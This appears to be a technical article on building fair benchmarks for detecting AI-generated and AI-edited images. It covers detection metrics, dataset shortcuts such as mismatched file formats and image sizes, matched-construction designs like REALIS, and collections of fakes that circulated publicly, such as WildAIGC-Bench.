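# How to Build a Fair Benchmark for Detecting AI-Generated and AI-Edited Images

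## What an image authenticity benchmark measures

An image authenticity benchmark is a labelled collection of pictures for measuring how well detectors tell photographs from images that AI made or altered. A detector is a system that takes an image and returns a score or a verdict. Some are visual detectors, which researchers train to classify images from their pixels. Others are multimodal models, which are language models that can also answer questions about images. Each picture's label gives the correct answer, so researchers can count a detector's errors. Newsrooms, courts and online platforms would like that count to predict how the detector will do on the pictures they receive, but whether it does depends on which pictures the builders chose.

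### One photograph in three versions

The Chinese outlet Dazhong News reported that someone submitted an edited photograph as evidence that a fire hazard was gone. The edit removed two parked vehicles and left most of the scene unchanged. *WildAIGC-Bench* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) includes the case in a collection of fakes that circulated in public.

The untouched photograph is an authentic image, because a camera took it and AI has neither generated nor altered any of its content. If a model describes the photograph in a sentence and an image generator creates a picture from that sentence, the result is a fully synthetic image. It may show a similar place with similar cars, but no camera recorded the scene. The version without the vehicles is a locally tampered image, a photograph in which AI has changed the content of one or more regions.

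Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2026) do this on a large scale in *DailyBench*. They start from one pool of photographs and have a model write a caption for each. Text-to-image generators turn the captions into new pictures. For the local edits, a language model picks object names from the caption, a second model draws a box around each object, and an editing model removes or replaces the object. The researchers drop any object whose box covers less than 2% or more than 30% of the picture.

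Some images are hard to classify. A phone app may use AI to change the colour temperature or blur the background while leaving every person and object in place. *Beyond Real or Fake* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives such retouching its own class because it need not make the picture's factual claim false. The paper's scheme distinguishes camera traces from the coherence of the scene. Retouching damages only the camera traces, tampering damages the camera traces and the scene in one place, and full synthesis damages both. The paper treats these as reference cases, since ordinary processing can also weaken camera traces and a synthetic scene can be perfectly coherent. Yu and colleagues instead instruct multimodal models to count AI enhancement as a positive and exclude only ordinary cropping and compression. The same retouched portrait could therefore be labelled fake in one benchmark and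 put in a separate category in another.

### How generators make images, and what they leave behind

One of the three families of image generator relevant to the benchmark is the generative adversarial network (GAN), which trains two networks against each other. One network produces images and the other tries to tell them from real ones. As both improve, the images become more realistic.

During training, a diffusion model learns to remove noise that has been gradually added to real images. To make a new picture, the model starts from noise and removes it step by step, usually guided by a text prompt. Many current systems are latent diffusion models, which do this work on a compressed representation and then use a decoder to turn the result into pixels.

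An autoregressive model builds an image as a sequence. It predicts each element from the elements before it, much as a language model predicts the next word, and then converts the finished sequence into a picture.

Detectors look for traces that generating or editing an image leaves behind. Boato, Montibeller and colleagues (2025), in *Don't Guess, Escalate*, distinguish visible errors, such as inconsistent lighting or impossible geometry, from invisible low-level traces. Newer generators make fewer visible errors, so detectors rely heavily on the low-level traces. A common method computes the image's frequency spectrum, which separates coarse patterns from fine ones, and looks for peaks or proportions that photographs do not have. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2019), in *CNN-generated images are surprisingly easy to spot... for now*, found regular dots and lines in the average spectra of most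 of the generators they studied, though two of the best GANs, ProGAN and BigGAN, showed few. Detectors can also check a photograph for the patterns of noise and colour processing that its camera left. A region where these patterns break off may come from another source.

A low-level trace can be strong evidence about one generator's fresh output but weak evidence about anything else. For example, the decoder of a latent diffusion model leaves a trace in the images it produces. *Déjà VAE* (Pandey, 2026) tests for this trace by compressing an image, decoding it again and measuring how much it changes. An image that already came out of that decoder hardly changes, while a photograph changes more. With the exact decoder and a threshold that wrongly flags 5% of photographs, the test caught 94–100% of the images from four versions of Stable Diffusion, a widely used open generator. With near-identical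 versions of the same decoders, it caught 7–42%. Resizing an image once and re-saving it as a JPEG, or blurring it mildly, lowered the performance of Pandey's trained detectors by 19 to 27 percentage points.

### The basic scores

A detector that gives verdicts can be right in two ways and wrong in two. Let TP be the number of AI-made or AI-altered images that it flags and FN the number that it misses. Let FP be the number of authentic images that it wrongly flags and TN the number that it correctly accepts. Then:

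- Recall = TP / (TP + FN)
- False-positive rate = FP / (FP + TN)
- Balanced accuracy = ½ × (recall + 1 − false-positive rate)

The table gives the counts for two detectors on the 600 AI images and 638 photographs in WildAIGC-Bench. The counts are calculated from the percentages that Yu and colleagues report. Gemini-3.8-Flash is a general-purpose multimodal model from Google, and FakeVLM is a multimodal model trained for forensic work.

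| Detector | AI images flagged (TP) | AI images missed (FN) | Photographs flagged (FP) | Photographs accepted (TN) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini-3.8-Flash | 360 | 240 | 10 | 628 |
| FakeVLM | 399 | 201 | 316 | 322 |

FakeVLM has higher recall than Gemini, 66.5% against 60.0%, but its false-positive rate on real photographs is 49.5%, against Gemini's 1.6%. Balanced accuracy, which accounts for both kinds of error, is 58.5% for FakeVLM and 79.2% for Gemini. A detector that flagged every image, or none, would score 50%.

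Balanced accuracy doesn't show which kind of error a detector makes. On the fully synthetic half of DailyBench, Jiang and colleagues measured 49.8% for both UniFD and LOTA, two visual detectors. UniFD accepted about 99% of the photographs as real and flagged fewer than 3% of the fakes from any generator, while LOTA flagged about 90% of both photographs and fakes. Neither would be useful to a fact-checker, but for different reasons, so a benchmark should report recall and the false-positive rate alongside balanced accuracy.

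All these numbers depend on a threshold, the score above which the detector calls an image fake. The ROC AUC does not. ROC stands for receiver operating characteristic, a curve that plots recall against the false-positive rate as the threshold moves, and AUC is the area under it. The area equals a probability. If F is the fake score of a randomly chosen AI image and A the fake score of a randomly chosen authentic one, then:

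- ROC AUC = P(F > A) + ½ × P(F = A)

Suppose that three fakes score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.3 and two photographs score 0.4 and 0.2. The fake scores higher in five of the six possible pairs of one fake and one photograph, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random guessing would give an AUC of 0.5 on average. At a threshold of 0.5, this detector has a recall of two thirds and no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 0.25 catches every fake but also flags one of the two photographs. The AUC is the same at both thresholds because it measures only how well the detector orders images, so someone still has to choose a threshold before the detector can be used.

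### A sample from a target population

The 1,238 images in WildAIGC-Bench are meant to represent a target population, the images on which someone will use the detector. Yu and colleagues define theirs as images that have circulated as photographic evidence for a claim. They also say how the sample differs from that population. It includes a fake only if some source documents how its maker produced or altered it, so it favours cases that somebody managed to trace. The proportion of fakes to photographs reflects how the images were collected, not how common fakes are in the target population.

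A larger sample reduces random error, but it doesn't correct for kinds of fake that the sample leaves out. If the 600 AI images were independent random draws from the population, a measured recall of 60% would have a margin of error of about plus or minus 4 percentage points. With 50,000 images, the margin would be less than half a point. But recall over a population is an average over the kinds of fake in it, weighted by how often each occurs. If a common kind is missing from the sample, adding more images of the other kinds only gives a more precise estimate of the wrong average.

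The visual detector SAFE shows how wrong the average can be. In tests by Jiang and colleagues, it reached a balanced accuracy of 95.6% on the 2023 benchmark GenImage. Neither of the two rates averaged in that figure can exceed 100%, so its mean recall there must have been at least 91%. On the fully synthetic part of DailyBench, which uses newer generators, its balanced accuracy was 54.5%. It still accepted 94–97% of the photographs, but it flagged fewer than 6% of the images from six of the seven generators and 78% of those from the seventh, OpenAI's GPT-Image 2. The prompts, image sizes and source of the photographs also differed between the benchmarks, so the comparison cannot isolate a cause. Whatever the cause, a person who had picked SAFE for its GenImage score would have had a detector that missed most of the newer generated images.

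Builders can also skew a sample on purpose. Jiang and colleagues tried adding images from Infinity, an autoregressive generator, and found that most recent detectors recognised them easily. One detector, DINO-Det, flagged 98.5% of the Infinity images but between 29% and 87% of those from the generators in the main set. They left Infinity out because they thought easy images would inflate the scores. This makes the test harder, but it also makes the score a worse estimate of performance on any population of images that includes output from such generators.

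### The open-world condition

In most real uses, the person checking an image does not know which generator, if any, produced it, whether someone edited all or part of it, or what has happened to the file since. Researchers call this the open-world condition, though they differ on which unknowns it includes.

*OpenSDI* (Wang, Huang and Hong, 2025) defines the detection task by the variety of what users ask for, the arrival of new diffusion models, and the range of manipulation from small edits to whole images. The fakes in its training set all come from Stable Diffusion 1.5, while those in its test set come from that generator and four others. *Is Artificial Intelligence Generated Image Detection a Solved Problem?* (Li, Yan and colleagues, 2025) adds later processing, which the OpenSDI definition leaves out, and describes the task as judging images from unknown sources after unknown degradation.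 The order of operations may also be unknown. Boato and colleagues point out that a modern fake often results from a chain of operations whose traces overlap and sometimes conflict.

Jia, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, offer a more exact way to put this. They describe a test environment by four things: the generator, the subject matter, the transformations the image has gone through, and the way it was acquired, for instance by photographing a screen. A detector f has an expected error R(f, e) in each environment e. They propose judging it by the worst of them:

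- Robust error of f = the largest R(f, e) over all environments e in the test

A benchmark's builders can withhold the generator's identity from the detector, but they can sample only from generators that exist and that they can access. The benchmark estimates open-world performance from a finite list of environments, so the accuracy of the estimate depends on which environments are on the list.

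### ForenSynths and GenImage

ForenSynths, the dataset of Wang and colleagues, is one of two older benchmarks that shaped the field. It tests whether a detector trained on images from one generator can recognise images from others. It holds images from 11 models, six of them GANs; the others include tools for sharpening images and for swapping faces. The researchers trained a detector on 720,000 images, half of them from ProGAN and half photographs, and tested it on everything else. They scored it by average precision, a ranking measure on which chance was 50%. The detector scored 98.5% on StyleGAN, a close relative of ProGAN, and 88.2% on BigGAN, but 63.9% on one of the sharpening models. On faces reshaped with Photoshop, it did no better than chance. The researchers warned that social media would compress and resize images more heavily than their tests did, and that a forger needs only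 one image that goes undetected.

Diffusion models then overtook GANs, and Zhu, Chen and colleagues responded with *GenImage* (2023). It combines 1.33 million photographs from ImageNet, a collection sorted into 1,000 classes such as dog breeds and household objects, with 1.35 million fakes of the same classes, made with seven diffusion models and BigGAN. Most of the prompts were "photo of" followed by the name of the class. A standard network trained on images from Stable Diffusion 1.4 scored 99.9% on new images from that generator but 54.9% on images from Midjourney, a commercial service. This gap made transfer between generators the central test, and *Spherical Multi-Prototype Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) still uses GenImage to train and compare detectors in the same way.

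Neither benchmark resembles the images that detectors are used on now. ForenSynths predates the diffusion models that most people use. In the comparison by Jia and colleagues, Wang and colleagues' detector averages 76.0% accuracy on ForenSynths and 53.3% on GenImage. GenImage has no generator later than 2023 and no locally tampered photographs. Its images show single nameable things, whereas a fake that matters might show a public event. Its builders applied all the blurring and compression themselves. It also stores its photographs as JPEGs and its fakes as PNGs, so a detector can score well by telling the two file formats apart.

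Builders of newer benchmarks disagree about which of these faults to fix first. Some want real and generated images to match as closely as possible in subject, size, format and processing, so that a detector can succeed only by finding traces of generation. Others want to use fakes that have circulated in public, including any damage done as they were shared. A third group wants to cover as many current generators and editing tools as possible, and to add new ones as they appear.

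## Matching real and generated images so that only their origin differs

GenImage's photographs are JPEGs and its fakes are PNGs, so a program could separate them by file extension alone, without being able to recognise a generated image. Researchers call such a difference a shortcut, because it reveals the label without being a trace of generation. If the photographs and fakes also differ in subject, size, format or quality, a high score could come from any of those differences. Controlled construction aims to make origin the only difference, so that nothing else can explain a high score.

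In *A Bias-Free Training Paradigm for More General AI-generated Image Detection*, Guillaro, Zingarini and colleagues (2024) trace concern about mismatched classes to 2013, when researchers noticed that a collection of tampered photographs used different JPEG qualities for its two classes. *Reduce the Artifacts Bias for More Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (2026) lists the most common differences now: subject, image size and shape, compression, preprocessing, collection procedure and the balance between classes.

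### Evidence that detectors use shortcuts

*Fake or JPEG?* (Grommelt, Weiss and colleagues, 2024) tested whether detectors exploit the difference in format between GenImage's real and generated images. Detectors missed more of the generated images after compression, but this could also happen because compression destroys the traces of generation. The paper therefore tested uncompressed photographs, which have no such traces, and found that a detector trained on GenImage's Midjourney images had partly learned to treat compression as a sign of authenticity. It classified 80.5% of the uncompressed photographs as real, 94.8% after light JPEG compression at quality 95, and all of them at quality 60.

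Detectors also used image size as a shortcut. GenImage's fakes come in four square sizes, while most of its photographs measure roughly 450 to 550 pixels on each side. Detectors made more mistakes on photographs close in size to the fakes in their training data.

Grommelt and colleagues then removed both differences from the training data by keeping only photographs in that size range with JPEG quality 96 and compressing the fakes to the same quality. This cut the training set from about 320,000 images to 75,000, but mean accuracy across GenImage's generators rose from 71.7% to 82.7% for one standard network and from 74.1% to 85.8% for another. However, detectors trained on Stable Diffusion lost about 7 points on Wukong, a generator whose images have the same size, which suggests that the shared size had inflated the earlier score.

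A detector's score can depend heavily on image format. SAFE scored 95.6% on GenImage in the tests by Jiang and colleagues, but when Chen, Xi and colleagues (2025) re-saved GenImage's fakes as JPEGs of quality 96 in *Dual Data Alignment Makes AI-Generated Image Detector Easier Generalizable*, its balanced accuracy was 50.3%. The format shortcut may not explain the whole loss, because re-saving may also have damaged the fine detail that SAFE relies on. Re-saving the fakes in this way has since become common, and Cao, Tu and colleagues (2026) describe it as established protocol in *Where Detectors Fail*.

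The format mismatch does not inflate every detector's score. In *How Fragile Are Training-Free AI-Generated Image Detectors?*, Zhou and Wang (2026) examined methods that compute a score from an existing model without training on real and fake examples. Re-saving all the images at one JPEG quality changed these methods' ROC AUC by at most 0.01. The correction had more effect on conclusions about robustness. Before it, one method appeared to work better on heavily compressed images than on clean ones, with an AUC of 0.762 against 0.740. The correction halved this implausible gain. The scores on clean images probably changed so little because methods that never trained on GenImage could not learn its format shortcut.

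Real and generated images collected from the web can also differ in more than their origin. Pandey found that all 14,863 photographs in Chameleon, a widely used benchmark of web images, are exactly 500 pixels wide, while only one of its 11,170 fakes is. A rule that labels images of any other width as fake catches 99.99% of the fakes with no false alarms.

To measure how much real detectors gained from differences in image size, Pandey gave each fake the dimensions of a randomly chosen photograph. This required resizing and recompressing the fakes, so Pandey also applied the same processing to a control set that kept its original shapes. The processing lowered recall by 5 to 11 points, and losing the size shortcut lowered it by at most 4. Pandey attributes the small effect of losing the shortcut to the detectors resizing or cropping every image to a fixed square, which removes most of the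 size difference.

Resizing images may not completely hide their original size. *What Are We Really Measuring?* (2026) tested three classifiers that identify which web collection an image came from on 1,000 computer-made textures with no recognisable content. The textures measured 100 by 100 pixels, a size common in the DataComp collection, and all three classifiers assigned the vast majority of them to DataComp.

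### Matching can introduce new differences

Synthbuster looks easier to repair because its builders generated each fake from a description of one particular photograph, but a single width threshold still separates the classes. The photographs are about 4,300 to 4,900 pixels wide, while the fakes range from 256 by 256 to 2,688 by 1,536 pixels.

A builder can shrink or crop each photograph to the size of the fake it is paired with. Shrinking keeps most of the scene but resamples every pixel, while cropping leaves the pixels unchanged but keeps only a small part of the scene. Pandey tried both and compared two detectors at a false-positive rate of 5%, with the threshold set on separate photographs. Pandey's own detector was trained only on photographs and their autoencoder copies, while SimLBR was trained on 162,000 generated images. With shrunken photographs, Pandey's detector had a recall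 of 84.5% and SimLBR had 80.3%. With cropped photographs, Pandey's had 68.2% and SimLBR had 77.9%. The fakes were the same both times, so the matching method alone reversed the ranking. Pandey concludes that there is no neutral solution for Synthbuster, and that builders should instead obtain photographs at the sizes their generators produce.

Differences in file format can also reveal which images are fake. The dataset in *Explaining AI-Image Detection* (2026) began with photographs in WebP and fakes in JPEG. JPEG compresses an image in small blocks, so saving everything as JPEG would give the fakes two layers of blocks on the same grid and the photographs only one. A detector could then learn to identify fakes by their double compression. Builders therefore have to match the processing history of the two classes as well as their final format.

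### Making the fake from the photograph

The closer a fake stays to a particular photograph, the fewer differences a detector can exploit. GenImage matches real and generated images only by the name of the object shown. DailyBench matches them by caption, which covers more of the scene, as does *A Comprehensive Dataset for Human vs. AI Generated Image Detection* (2026), with 96,000 real and synthetic images. *BIAS-ID* (2026) also describes the reverse procedure, in which builders start with the fakes and find similar photographs by reverse image search.

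Two designs go further and pass the real photograph through part of a generator. They are meant to produce training data, but they also show how closely a benchmark's builders could match real and generated images.

In B-Free, Guillaro and colleagues use the inpainting version of Stable Diffusion 2.1, which normally takes a photograph, a mask marking the region to fill, and a text prompt. Given an empty mask, the model regenerates the whole photograph with the same content. They also used the model to replace one object with another, and pasted the original background back into some of these versions. They made 309,102 fakes from 51,517 photographs, six for each.

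They then trained the same detector on different kinds of fake image and tested it on seven generators and three social platforms. The table gives the averages.

| Fakes in the training data | Balanced accuracy | ROC AUC |
|---|---|---|
| Generated from captions | 61.9% | 0.935 |
| Autoencoder copies of the photographs | 80.7% | 0.946 |
| Photographs regenerated with an empty mask | 81.4% | 0.947 |
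| The same, plus replaced objects and extra distortions | 96.4% | 0.993 |

Balanced accuracy rises by almost 20 points between the first row and the third, while the AUC hardly changes. The detector trained on captioned fakes already ranked images well, but its scores fell on the wrong side of the fixed threshold, and closer matching mainly corrected that. The large gain in the last row came from adding local edits and distortions, so it reflects greater variety as much as closer matching.

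Even an autoencoder copy that looks identical to its photograph can differ from it systematically. Chen and colleagues found that SAFE flagged 93% of such copies, and that the rate dropped sharply once they removed some of the finest detail. Their explanation is that JPEG compression had stripped this detail from the photographs and the autoencoder had put some back. Their method, Dual Data Alignment, has three steps:

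1. Pass the photograph through the autoencoder of a Stable Diffusion model.
2. Replace the finest detail in the copy, measured by spatial frequency, with the photograph's own.
3. Blend the two pixel by pixel: x_mix = r × x_real + (1 − r) × x_copy, where r is a random number between 0 and a chosen maximum.

The DDA-COCO test set consists of photographs and copies whose fine detail has been matched to the originals. SAFE flagged 0.5% of the copies, and six other detectors built without such copies flagged between 1% and 30%. A detector trained with matched copies flagged 94.3%. On the web images in Chameleon, its balanced accuracy was 74.3%, compared with 62.8% for the same network trained with unmatched copies.

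Pandey found the opposite difference, with copies that were smoother than the original photographs. A detector trained on them flagged 29.8% of mildly blurred photographs. Adding blurred photographs to the training data as authentic examples reduced that to 5.0%. The two findings may concern different levels of detail. In both cases the shortcut was invisible, and the researchers found it only by testing for it.

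Matching images this closely limits what a benchmark can measure. An autoencoder copy shows exactly what the camera recorded, so a fact-checker would have little reason to reject it. DDA-COCO is a good test of whether a detector can detect one kind of trace, but recall on these copies doesn't estimate recall on fakes made to deceive.

### How REALIS builds its two classes

*REALIS* (Gushchin, Abud and colleagues, 2026) applies controlled construction to fully synthetic images. Its dataset holds 1.43 million images and covers 42 text-to-image generators.

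The filtering started with 13 million candidate photographs from the web. It removed duplicates, low-quality images, small or very elongated images, collages, images dominated by text, very empty or very crowded scenes, and stock photographs with watermarks. The quality thresholds were based on the fakes in other benchmarks, so that the photographs would not be systematically sharper or more attractive than the fakes. A multimodal model then checked the remaining photographs, leaving about 2.9 million, or 22% of the candidates.

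For each real image, a multimodal model wrote a detailed description, and a language model shortened it to a prompt of about 35 to 50 words. Its instructions were to keep the type of image, the subjects and their number, and to invent nothing. The length matters because some older generators read only 77 tokens, or word fragments. Each prompt went to three or four randomly chosen generators, which produced about 8.4 million fakes in total. Every generator received the same wording so that differences between generators would not reflect differences in prompting.

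In a second round of filtering, the researchers took limits for brightness, complexity, frequency content and quality from the photographs and applied them to both photographs and fakes. To remove failed generations, another multimodal model scored each fake from 1 to 10 on four qualities, and fakes had to score at least 6.5 on each. This left 1.3 million photographs and 2.9 million fakes.

The researchers then described each image by its subject, the objects in it, its type, and its quality and frequency measurements. They compressed this description into 12 numbers, making each image a point in a 12-dimensional space. For the main part of the dataset, they divided the space into 20 clusters and drew equally from each, so that common subjects such as people outdoors would not outnumber rarer ones such as aerial views. The validation and test sets each contain 2,500 photographs and 2,500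 fakes from every cluster, for a total of 100,000 images per set.

Each photograph stayed in the same split as all the fakes made from it. Otherwise, a detector could be trained on one fake of a scene and tested on a near-duplicate.

### The density-ratio rule

A separate subset, REALIS-Expert, is meant to hold the images that are hardest to attribute. The rule for choosing them compares how common photographs and fakes are around each point x of the 12-dimensional space:

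- r(x) = p_real(x) / p_gen(x)
- Keep x if |log r̂(x)| ≤ 0.5

Here p_real and p_gen are the densities of photographs and fakes, and r̂ is the estimate of their ratio. With natural logarithms, the rule keeps an image if photographs are between 0.61 and 1.65 times as dense as fakes around it. If the classes were equally large, someone who knew only the 12 numbers would then put the chance that the image is a photograph between 38% and 62%.

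The researchers estimate each density from the distance to an image's nearest neighbours of that class:

- p̂(x) = k / (n × V)

In this formula, n is the number of images in the class, and V is the volume of the smallest ball around x that contains k of them. In 12 dimensions, volume grows with the twelfth power of the radius, so if both classes have the same n and k, an image passes only if its two radii differ by about 4% or less.

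The rule kept about 12% of the pool, or roughly 500,000 images. Two more selections followed, and the table shows how the mean ROC AUC of existing detectors fell.

| Images remaining after | Mean ROC AUC | Fall |
|---|---|---|
| General filtering | 0.826 | |
| Density-ratio rule | 0.809 | 0.017 |
| Restriction to the hardest generators | 0.723 | 0.086 |
| Quality score of at least 8 on every measure | 0.716 | 0.007 |

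The density-ratio rule accounts for about 15% of the total fall and the choice of generators for almost 80%, so the Expert subset is hard mostly because of which generators it includes. The matching is still useful, since the prompts and shared filters had already removed many differences before the first row, and a different order of steps could divide the fall differently. But a low score on Expert alone is not evidence that a detector previously relied on differences in subject or quality.

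### Results on clean images

Detectors that score high on GenImage often score much lower on REALIS-Expert. The table gives ROC AUC for five visual detectors on clean images, without the simulated sharing damage that REALIS adds in a separate version. The Expert columns cover its seven openly available generators.

| Detector | GenImage, as released | Expert, as released | Expert, after training on REALIS |
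|---|---|---|---|
| RINE | 0.973 | 0.547 | 0.851 |
| SAFE | 0.891 | 0.469 | 0.628 |
| SPAI | 0.854 | 0.737 | 0.827 |
| UniFD | 0.801 | 0.440 | 0.823 |
| DRCT | 0.670 | 0.656 | 0.826 |

RINE falls from nearly perfect on GenImage to nearly random on the matched benchmark, while DRCT, the weakest of the five detectors on GenImage, scores about the same on both. The two benchmarks also use different generators, so the fall cannot be attributed to shortcuts alone. Multimodal models without special training did not recover the lost performance. The best of the 18 tested, Qwen3-VL 235B, reached 0.734, and the median was 0.625.

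Gushchin and colleagues also found that the AUC, averaged over 16 detectors, varied by about 0.31 from the easiest generator to the hardest, but by only 0.05 between types of content. The effect of content may be small partly because the researchers had matched content between the real and generated images.

### Objections and the designers' replies

Matching holds only for the features that the builders measured. Gushchin and colleagues acknowledge that two images can be close in the 12-dimensional space and still differ in their pixels. Some of this difference is intended, because a detector has to find some trace, but an unmeasured shortcut would also survive. The two classes can still differ within the limits applied to both, and the team mentions no common file format when describing how it built the clean sets. A detector trained on REALIS could owe part of a high score on its clean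 test set, such as RINE's 0.96, to such a difference.

The researchers checked whether their rule tracks actual difficulty. For fakes, the strongest correlation between an image's distance from the balanced region and detectors' errors was −0.15. Detectors made more errors near the balance point, as expected, but a correlation of that size accounts for about 2% of the variation. The researchers argue that the correlation has to be small because their features contain no low-level forensic information. However, the same appendix lists frequency, noise and forensic measurements among the features, which weakens that argument.

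The team chose not to build a much harder subset from the images that existing detectors get wrong, because future detectors with different weaknesses would then be tested on their predecessors' mistakes. This is a good reason, although detector results did influence the choice of generators. The team left out older GANs partly because detectors identified their images almost perfectly in early trials, and partly because these GANs followed the detailed prompts badly, which would have reintroduced a difference in subject between the real and generated images.

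Filtering is a more serious problem for anyone who wants to know how often a detector will be wrong in use. Only a tenth of the 13 million candidate photographs reached the final pool. Removing duplicates does no harm, but filtering also removed collages, watermarked pictures and text-heavy images, which are common online, and REALIS gives no false-positive rate for them. Its fakes are also better than average because a model removed the failures, although people do share clumsy fakes. The stated reason for excluding all these images is that they would let detectors succeed for the wrong reasons. That justifies removing them for comparing how well detectors pick up traces of generation, but an estimate of errors in use would have to include them in realistic proportions.

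Some shortcuts may also be real clues. If the fakes that reach a newsroom tend to have unusual dimensions, a detector that uses them will do better there than a matched test predicts. Grommelt and colleagues assume that such differences are absent in real use. That is plausible for file format, which changes whenever someone re-saves an image, but the assumption would have to be tested for each target population.

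REALIS also contains no local edits, because every fake in it starts from a text prompt. A local edit like the one in the fire-hazard case matches its photograph more closely than any image generated from a prompt can. Gushchin and colleagues measured the gap between real and generated images in several datasets. Only XPlainVerse, whose builders made the fakes by editing photographs, had a smaller gap than Expert. Builders who want closely matched images therefore have a reason to include edited photographs.

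### Do matched scores predict performance in use?

B-Free and Dual Data Alignment improved detection on web images, which shows that matched data can help in training. A matched benchmark is useful for a different purpose, predicting performance, if the detectors that do well on it also do well on images from the target population, and if it predicts this better than an unmatched benchmark does.

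The REALIS results allow a rough first look, because the team ran the same 11 detectors, without retraining them, on four datasets. These were REALIS-Expert, GenImage and two broader collections, Chameleon and WildFake, which covers 23 generators. The rank correlations below are calculated from the team's AUC figures. A correlation of 1 means that the detectors rank in the same order on two datasets, and 0 means that the orders are unrelated.

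| Benchmark used to predict | Order on Chameleon (11 detectors) | Order on WildFake (10 detectors) |
|---|---|---|
| REALIS-Expert (closely matched) | 0.71 | −0.03 |
| GenImage (known shortcuts) | −0.05 | 0.45 |

The matched benchmark is a much better guide to results on Chameleon, but the unmatched one is the better guide for WildFake. Retraining detectors on REALIS gave a similar split, raising AUC for nine of ten on Chameleon and lowering it for seven of nine on WildFake, excluding one detector whose training failed. The retrained detectors may have lost a shortcut that works on WildFake or become worse at recognising images from its generators. These figures cannot settle the question, because there are so few detectors and neither collection was drawn from a defined population.

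A better test of matching would compare two versions of one benchmark, made with the same generators, with photographs matched to fakes in only one version. Researchers would run a few dozen detectors on both versions and on a separate set of images from the target population, such as the circulated fakes in WildAIGC-Bench. If the matched version predicted the detectors' ranking on that separate set more accurately, this would show that matching helps in choosing a detector. To justify quoting the matched version's error rates, researchers would also need to show that it predicts recall and the false-positive rate at thresholds fixed in advance.

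## Collecting fakes that have circulated as evidence

A benchmark builder who matches photographs to fakes chooses the subjects, prompts, edits and file formats in advance. People who share fakes crop, caption, screenshot and recompress them, use tools that appear in no benchmark, and sometimes change a single detail of a genuine photograph. The case for collecting circulated fakes is that nobody knows this mix well enough to reproduce it, so a benchmark has to sample it. If the sample resembles what a newsroom receives, including clumsy fakes and damaged files, a detector's error rates on the sample directly estimate the error rates the newsroom would see when using it.

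*Real-Time Deepfake Detection in the Real-World* (Cavia, Horwitz and colleagues, 2024) gave early evidence that detectors can do well on older benchmarks and much worse on images from social networks. The paper's own detector, trained on ProGAN images as was usual then, had an average precision of 98.9% across 16 generators from older benchmarks. On images from social networks, six detectors trained this way scored between 47.8% and 79.9%. After retraining on 1,200 photographs and 1,200 fakes from Reddit, they scored between 85.0% and 93.7%. The retrained detectors did poorly on the older benchmarks, however, so the collected images differed from those benchmarks in more than difficulty.

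### How earlier builders identified fakes

People who collect circulating images did not make them, so they need other evidence that an image is fake. Most early benchmark builders relied on the person who posted it. For WildRF, Cavia and colleagues manually searched Reddit, X and Facebook, taking fakes from hashtags such as #midjourney and #aigenerated and photographs from hashtags such as #nofilter. *Micro-Defects Expose Macro-Fakes* (2026) dates the Reddit images to 2017–2022 and the X and Facebook images to 2021–2024, so current generators are missing. *Raising the Bar of AI-generated Image Detection with CLIP* (2023) includes a test set that later papers call SynthWildX. It has 500 photographs and 1,500 fakes from X, with the generator (DALL-E 3, Midjourney or Adobe Firefly) identified from the fakes' tags and annotations.

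The fakes in the Chameleon dataset come from ArtStation, Civitai and Liblib, where users post AI art. Yan, Li and colleagues (2024) collected more than 150,000 of them for *A Sanity Check for AI-generated Image Detection*. After automatic filtering, two people judged each remaining image without knowing that AI had made it, and the team kept only the 11,170 that both took for photographs. Recall on Chameleon therefore estimates a detector's recall on AI images that fool people, and its recall on other AI images may differ. The real photographs came from sites such as Unsplash, where photographers share their work.

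Konstantinidou, Papadopoulou and colleagues (2025) built ITW-SM, the dataset in *Navigating the Challenges of AI-Generated Image Detection in the Wild*, from 5,000 fakes posted by accounts that openly share AI images and 5,000 photographs posted by verified accounts, all on Facebook, Instagram, LinkedIn and X. They kept fakes with obvious flaws because people post those too, but they removed screenshots, memes and watermarked images. *MIRAGE* (2025) also includes a wide range of quality in its definition of detection in the wild, and adds that photographs and fakes should come from the same setting, such as one social media feed.

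In all four collections, someone had openly presented the image as AI-made, so fakes meant to deceive were rarely included. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Lee and colleagues, 2025) instead gathered 1,975 suspected fakes from users of TrueMedia.org, a non-profit checking service used mainly by journalists, and from posts that X users had flagged in Community Notes. The real photographs and the fakes therefore came from the same sources. Seven people labelled the material by tracing sources, reading fact-checks and looking for visible signs of generation, and they dropped anything they could not classify. However, the team kept only images with realistic faces, which would have excluded the edited fire-hazard photograph.

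Three open-source image detectors scored 45% lower in ROC AUC on this set than on earlier benchmarks. No commercial system reached 90% accuracy, according to *Continuously Evolving Deepfake Detection* (2026).

The early scores on these collections are now out of date. The table compares them with October 2026 results for OmniAID, a recent visual detector. Yu and colleagues tested it on four of the five collections and on WildAIGC-Bench.

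| Collection | Best score in the original paper, without training on the collection | OmniAID, balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| SynthWildX (2023) | 84.5% accuracy | 95.3% |
| WildRF (2024) | 68.3% accuracy | 98.6% |
| Chameleon (2024) | 65.8% accuracy | 93.7% |
| ITW-SM (2025) | 0.982 ROC AUC | 95.7% |
| WildAIGC-Bench (2026) | | 62.5% |

*Relative Patch Response Learning for Generalizable AI-Generated Image Detection* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that its new detector, like OmniAID, scores highly on in-the-wild benchmarks, averaging 93.7% across three of them. Either detectors have become good at recognising circulated fakes, or the older collections lack the difficult ones. OmniAID's score in the last row supports the second explanation.

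### From a news report to a labelled image

To build WildAIGC-Bench, Yu and colleagues follow events and claims instead of generators or accounts. Their procedure has four steps:

1. The language models GPT, Gemini and Qwen run scheduled searches for candidate images on news sites, fact-checking sites and related social media posts.
2. GPT discards irrelevant candidates. For each of the others it drafts a record of the source page, the claim that the image accompanied and the evidence that AI was involved.
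3. Human reviewers check that the evidence concerns that particular image and establishes that AI made or edited it.
4. The reviewers remove duplicates, unusable files, obviously stylised artwork and weakly supported cases. They keep screenshots and compressed files as long as the image is legible.

Evidence that an image is fake can be a statement by the maker, a visible generator mark, a comparison with the original photograph or a published investigation. A false caption is not enough, because people also attach false stories to genuine photographs. Reviewers do not guess the generator from an image's style, and the benchmark can include an image even if nobody knows which model made it.

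The team did not use an AI-image detector to select images. Using one would have favoured fakes that the detector catches. Detection tools may still have influenced the selection indirectly, because some fact-checkers cite a positive test for SynthID, the invisible watermark that Google's generators embed. This makes fakes from those generators easier to document than others.

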